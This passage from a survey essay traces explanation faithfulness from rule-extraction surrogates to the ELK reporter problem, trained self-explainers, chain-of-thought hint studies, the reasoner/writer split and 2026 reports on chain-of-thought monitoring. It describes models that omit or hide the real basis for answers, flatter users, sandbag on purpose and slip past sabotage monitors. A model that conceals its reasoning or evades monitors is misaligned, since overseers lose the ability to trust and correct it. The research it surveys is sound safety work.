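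This argument is convincing for a surrogate meant to imitate the whole solver. If a readable tree gives the same output as a network in every possible case, the tree can replace the network. If it doesn't, then in some cases the tree's explanation supports an answer the network didn't give.

Rudin's argument treats an explanation as an approximation, which is wrong wherever it differs from the original. A partial account of one decision has omissions instead, and an omission makes it wrong only if it leads the reader to a false conclusion. For example, "The program compared the pump's age, seven, with a limit of five" leaves out most of the pump adviser, and nobody could use it to advise on another pump, but everything it includes is true.

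Partial accounts are possible for neural networks too. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) presents a method that, according to Craven and Shavlik, can verify that a rule is consistent with a network. For example, it might confirm that the network recommends replacing every obstructed pump older than ten years. That rule would be reliable, even though it gives no prediction for a six-year-old pump. It would still describe only the network's outputs, so it could be true of a network that uses serial numbers instead of age, if all pumps over ten years old have serial numbers in the old format.

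Rudin also objects that partial accounts may leave out too much to be useful. Her example is a picture of a dog with highlights on the pixels that affected a classifier's output. The highlights look almost the same whether they are meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". They may correctly show which parts of the picture the classifier used without showing how it used them.

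Rudin recommends using a readable model as the solver. She argues that for data with meaningful features this often sacrifices little or no accuracy, and cites a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, by contrast, networks beat C4.5's trees by 3 to 13.5 percentage points. Rudin would object that they compared the methods on fixed data sets, whereas analysts with a readable model can spot faults in the data and improve it. A builder can try both kinds of model on a particular problem to see whether the readable one is less accurate.

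### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also expected that no explanation method would be faithful in every case, but they concluded instead that researchers should measure when a method is faithful enough to be useful. Researchers kept finding counterexamples that showed one method after another to be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because they too assumed that an explanation is a simplified approximation of the model, so it is bound to deviate from the model for some inputs.

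They proposed grading a method's faithfulness separately for different models and tasks, and for different regions of the input. Grading by region weakens Rudin's point about 90% agreement. For example, the surrogate that scores 96% overall is entirely dependable about the advice for pumps up to five years old, and a mechanic who knows this can ignore it for older ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg also insisted that convincing explanations and faithful ones need separate tests. They argued that people shouldn't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they knew how the model worked they wouldn't need one. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and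 so make better decisions, even though every explanation was false.

Jacovi and Goldberg observed that the agreement rate relies on an assumption that two models give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way. The solver that reads serial numbers and the surrogate that tests age break this assumption, yet the surrogate would still have a perfect agreement rate. A more useful grade would add the results of changing one feature at a time. These would show the mechanic that the surrogate gives the right advice for every pump in the present fleet, but not for a pump whose age and serial format don't match, such as an old pump with a new number plate.

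## Language models that solve and explain, 2021 to 2026

With TREPAN, readers at least know which program solved the problem and which one explains it. A language model solves and explains in a single stream of text. It is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes one token at a time. OpenAI and other developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before answering.

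### Where the division lies

Suppose the mechanic describes his seven-year-old pump to a reasoning model and mentions that his manager would like a new one. Up to four stages lie between his question and what he reads:

1. Internal computation: for each token, the layers of the network convert the text so far into long lists of numbers, known as activations, and then into a probability for every possible next token.
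2. Chain of thought: the model writes that low pressure and high current suggest an obstructed impeller, and that parts for a pump this old may be hard to find.
3. Final answer: the model recommends replacing the pump and gives a reason.
4. Summary: some products also show users a shortened version of the chain of thought. ChatGPT did so for the o1 models in 2024, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*.

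The internal computation is clearly part of the solver. The chain of thought is too, because a network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation on each token, and writing down an intermediate result, such as "the impeller is obstructed", lets the model use it in later steps. People also read this text as an account of how the model reached its answer, so the same text is used for both solving and explaining.

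MYCIN's inference engine recorded its own steps, but a language model has no mechanism that copies the steps of its internal computation into its chain of thought. The model generates the chain of thought as it does any other text, and training may reward that text for leading to good answers whether or not it describes how the network found them.

The final answer mostly serves to communicate, although the model still computes every token of it and can depart from its chain of thought. A summary of the chain of thought serves only to communicate. Even an accurate summary can mislead the mechanic if his manager's wish influenced the model but doesn't appear in the chain of thought. He could check for this with the counterfactual test, by deleting the remark about his manager and asking again.

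### A reporter that reads the solver's internals

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether developers could train a communicator on a model's internal computation rather than rely on the text the model writes. Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for a person to operate. A neural network called the predictor takes in a camera's view and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

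Some of those actions may tamper with the camera, so that the video still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its activations to predict that video correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

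The reporter has to learn from examples, and people can supply reliable answers only for cases they understand. This training could produce two quite different reporters. The direct translator finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

| Case | Person's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
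|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its stand | It is in the room | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off in view of the camera | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens with a photograph and takes it | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a flawless false picture | It is in the room | No | Yes |

The training data can contain only cases like the first three, so both reporters answer every training question correctly. Because training adjusts the network to reduce its errors, it does not favour either one. Labelling mistakes would favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. If 10 of 1,000 labels are wrong because the labellers misjudged what they saw, a perfect direct translator matches 990 of them and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

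The sentence about spare parts posed the same difficulty for the pump adviser, but a tester could look for an exception to it, whereas here the exceptions are the cases people can't label. Rex's communicator received only selected clues about its solver, while the human simulator has access to everything the predictor computed but doesn't use most of it.

#### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

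Christiano and colleagues proposed fixes and then looked for a reporter that would defeat each one. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and supplies the labels. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer careful enough to check for every trick a human operator could think of. That reporter would answer all the training questions correctly but fail on a trick that relies on physics no person knows.

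Another proposal uses AI assistants to teach people whatever the predictor has learned. But finding useful patterns through training may take much less computation than turning them into science that people understand. The predictor could then keep using patterns its labellers don't understand, unless the developers used far more computation for the assistants than for the predictor.

A later proposal, in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. This is meant to penalise a reporter that ignores the state. The counterexample is a human simulator that uses the state as a source of random numbers. When the video is ambiguous, it uses these numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and reports that one. Its answers then depend on the state but do not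 reveal what the state represents.

#### How strong the argument is

The simplest objection is that the owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but doubt they would be enough against a system capable of very complex plans. They also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

One might also object that the argument treats both the predictor and the person as Bayes nets (networks of variables linked by probabilities), while real neural networks are much messier. Christiano and colleagues reply that if a method fails in this simple case, the added complexity of the real case is unlikely to make it work.

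A harder objection is that training may be more likely to produce one reporter than another with the same score. The predictor has already computed what happened, so translating that may be easier to learn than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues call this plausible at first sight, and they don't claim to know which reporter training would find. They reject a method as soon as they can describe one realistic way for it to fail, because they want methods that work however capable the models become. This standard is reasonable for that goal, but experiments would be needed to estimate how often a reporter trained today would mislead its users.

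### Explainers trained on experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their labels from experiments on the model they wanted to explain, the target. They then trained another copy of the target, or a different model, to predict the results in words. The explainers answered three kinds of question:

- What does a feature respond to? A feature is a pattern in the activations. If it responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
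- What happens if someone changes an activation? The target reads "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace some of its activations with those it has for "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the next word changes, and to what.
- What happens if someone removes part of the input? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A". The explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint.

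The third kind uses the counterfactual test to train the explainer. For the last two kinds, the table gives the share of answers in which the explainer correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be. The target was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Explainer | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
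| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The low scores in the last row are important because they show that a model can explain many other things in fluent English but, without training, fail to explain how a hint affects its own answers. Before training, the model predicted that removing a hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the hint made a difference in about half of them.

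Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the first two rows as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. In describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the same model scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A Llama model almost nine times as large scored 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1, not significantly different from Llama-3.1-8B's own score.

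So the advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, which other models can have too. Li and colleagues also suggest that this similarity predicts how well an explainer works. Strictly speaking, none of their explainers explains itself, because training changes the explainer while the target stays fixed. But similar activations greatly reduce the training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, the Llama explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure.

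This approach avoids part of the reporter problem. A human simulator would do badly on the removed hints, because the label is what the target did, regardless of what people believe it did. But no experiment of this kind produces a label for "Is the diamond in the room?" Removing a piece of input shows what the network's output depends on, and someone still has to find out what the network has represented about the world. The feature descriptions are also limited because they are short English phrases, so a feature that matches no human concept would get the closest available phrase, even if it fits poorly.

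An explainer that is right about hints 83.4% of the time is wrong roughly one time in six, and its wrong answers look like its right ones. Users can check an answer by removing the hint and running the target again, a remedy they lacked with many surrogates. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

Other groups have trained models to translate activations into text more generally. In their review of related work, Li and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Pan and others that trains one model to answer questions about another model's input, given only the activations. Karvonen and colleagues (2026), among others, have since scaled it up. The method resembles the reporter of 2021 and has the same weakness. Trainers can check answers about the input because they have the input, but they need the explainer most for questions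 whose answers they can't check.

### How often a chain of thought mentions a hint

Most researchers have studied the chain of thought instead, since anyone can read it without special tools. In a common experiment, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

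In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention the hints they use. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% in those tests. Chen and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, in a setting that made the models rely more on hints. The models mentioned this less than 2% of the time. Explanations that usually omit the deciding factor are a poor guide to why a model answered as it did.

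Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, excluding those with a hint that only reordered the options. Another language model classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not consistently higher for larger models.

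| Hint | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models were most likely to acknowledge hints that suggested cheating and least likely to acknowledge social pressure, such as the manager's wish for a new pump. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may be more likely to mention a hint that looks like a problem than one that helps.

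#### What the percentages depend on

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition alone can change the result substantially. A second classifier, which searched for telltale phrases and used judges only when it found none, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with the judge's 53.9%, probably because a model can mention the professor's opinion and then present its answer as the product of independent reasoning. A phrase search counts that as disclosure, whereas the judge had to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

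Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because any change to a prompt can change an answer. The hint that only reordered the options produced 186 switches to the chosen wrong answer. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "previous conversation" hint were accidental, and none of those responses mentioned the hint, then models acknowledged it in about 50% of the remaining 464 switches, compared with 35.5% of all 650. Young ran each question without a hint only once per model, so we can't tell how many switches were accidental.

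Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. A rough keyword count found it mentioned in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select one answer, and a short reply could leave out the hint along with everything else. Either way, a communicator given only the final answer could not report the hint in most of these cases.

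#### Reasoning without planted hints

Hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. In a pump workshop, a model might answer yes both to "Is pump A more reliable than pump B?" and to "Is pump B more reliable than pump A?", with a plausible argument for each. At least one of those arguments can't be the real basis for a consistent judgement. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly gave plausible reasons that were not the real basis for their choices. Reasoning models did better than other models on the paper's tests but were still not entirely faithful.

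Another test is to alter the chain of thought, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and check whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that text. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites an objection from Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, rather than how the model works internally. For example, comparing outputs could not have distinguished the merged pump rules from the originals.

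Young describes a design by Lyu and colleagues that makes part of the explanation faithful by construction. The language model translates the question into a program, and an ordinary computer runs it to get the answer. Readers can inspect the steps that produced the result, much as they could with MYCIN. They still have to trust the translation, and many questions, such as whether a manager's preference should count, don't translate into a program.

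### One model to reason and another to write

During training, people and automatic graders rate a model's answers, and they tend to prefer answers that sound helpful and contain nothing objectionable. If these preferences also shape the chain of thought, the model may learn to leave objectionable reasoning out of it while still acting on that reasoning.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, proposed dividing the work between two models. The first, which he called "Shoggoth" and later "Mind", writes the chain of thought and reaches a conclusion. The second, "Face", reads both and writes the text that users see. Raters reward or penalise only that text.

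In the pump example, the reasoner might write, "The evidence for replacement is thin, but the manager wants a new pump, so the user will be pleased." The writer turns this into "We recommend a replacement, given the pump's age." A developer who compares the two texts can see what the writer left out. EES was designed to make its explaining component faithful, whereas Kokotajlo's proposal assumes that the writer will flatter and is meant to keep the reasoner's notes honest so that someone other than the user can inspect them. The mechanic sees only the writer's text and so gets no direct benefit.

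#### A test of the split

lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, showed that pressure on the answer can reach the chain of thought even if no grader reads it. When they penalised a model for some property of its final output, that property could also disappear from the chain of thought. They called this feedback spillover.

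Training a model to write inoffensive answers can also make its chain of thought look harmless, in two ways. A single model uses the same parameters to write both, so the training may make everything it writes inoffensive. The chain of thought is also part of the input for the answer, so a harmless-looking chain of thought makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, and training therefore rewards it.

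A little notation shows which of these the split removes. Let *x* be the task, *c* the chain of thought and *y* the answer. The reward has two parts, *R*<sub>task</sub> for solving the problem and *R*<sub>look</sub> for how the answer looks. With separate models, a standard training step moves their parameters in these directions:

- reasoner: (*R*<sub>task</sub> + *R*<sub>look</sub>) × ∇ log *p*(*c* | *x*)
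- writer: (*R*<sub>task</sub> + *R*<sub>look</sub>) × ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*)

Here ∇ log *p* is the direction that makes the text more likely. The models no longer share parameters, which closes the first route. But *R*<sub>look</sub> is still in the reasoner's update, so the reasoner still learns to write whatever helps the writer look good. A follow-up paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, adds a second measure, removing *R*<sub>look</sub> from the first line so that the reasoner is rewarded only for completing the task.

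These measures made the chain of thought easier to monitor, with equal or better task performance, in two of the three settings the follow-up tested. This supports Kokotajlo's idea but shows his original version was incomplete. Rohin Shah, commenting on the first note, pointed out that its model faced a single task with an easy way to cheat, which probably required little or no reasoning. A model that has to work out a complicated deception in its chain of thought may find it harder to leave the deception out.

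#### Objections to the split

Running two models takes more compute than running one, though at most twice as much if they are the same size, and the writer could be smaller because its job is easier. The more serious objections concern what the reasoner learns. A commenter posting as abramdemski argued that even if nobody trains the reasoner to deceive, its training favours thoughts that are useful to a deceptive writer. If a developer later discards the writer and trains the reasoner to behave well, the reasoner may keep some of its skill at planning deception, and the new training could teach it to keep such plans out of its text.

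A developer who finds deception in the reasoner's notes also faces a dilemma, because training against it could make the notes unreliable, while leaving it alone doesn't fix the problem. For these reasons abramdemski thought the split was valuable as an experiment but made little sense as a safety method for a product. He accepted that a lie detector that works only some of the time is better than none. This seems right as long as developers treat incriminating notes as a reason to stop and don't treat clean notes as proof that nothing is wrong.

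A reasoner's choice of words might also carry information that another model can use but a person can't see. A third model, a paraphraser, could scramble such patterns by rewording the notes before the writer reads them. According to abramdemski, this works only if the paraphraser varies the wording enough and the patterns can't manipulate the paraphraser.

These measures remove a reward for hiding things, but they don't make the reasoner's notes complete. The manager's wish could still influence the activations without appearing in the notes, as many of the hints did.

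### What developers reported in 2026

Developers use chains of thought to supervise models as well as to explain answers. A monitor, often another language model, reads the text and flags signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and answers alone, but warns that changes in training or further scaling could weaken it. A monitor can work even when the text misdescribes much of the computation, as long as bad plans usually leave some sign in the text.

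Keeping graders away from the chain of thought has proved difficult. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown the chains of thought to the language models grading some of its reinforcement learning. If a grader marks down an incriminating passage, the model learns to omit the passage but may not stop the behaviour. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake had not made its models' reasoning harder to monitor. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis.

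In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its chain of thought was less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

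These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. But in everyday use, a drop in incriminating passages could mean that a model misbehaves less or conceals more, and the passages alone aren't enough to tell which. The instructed tests are informative because the testers know what the model was told to do.

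Another concern is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a design that passes the text through the same layers repeatedly so the network can do more computation before it writes each token. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until readers could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Kokotajlo called for an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

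OpenAI concluded that developers also need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. One candidate is an explainer that reads the model's activations. Tests in which a model is told to underperform could supply some of the labels the explainer needs, because the testers know the correct description of the model's behaviour. It is unclear whether an explainer trained on such tests would recognise sabotage that nobody had asked for. This is a version of the question Christiano and colleagues raised about easy and hard cases.
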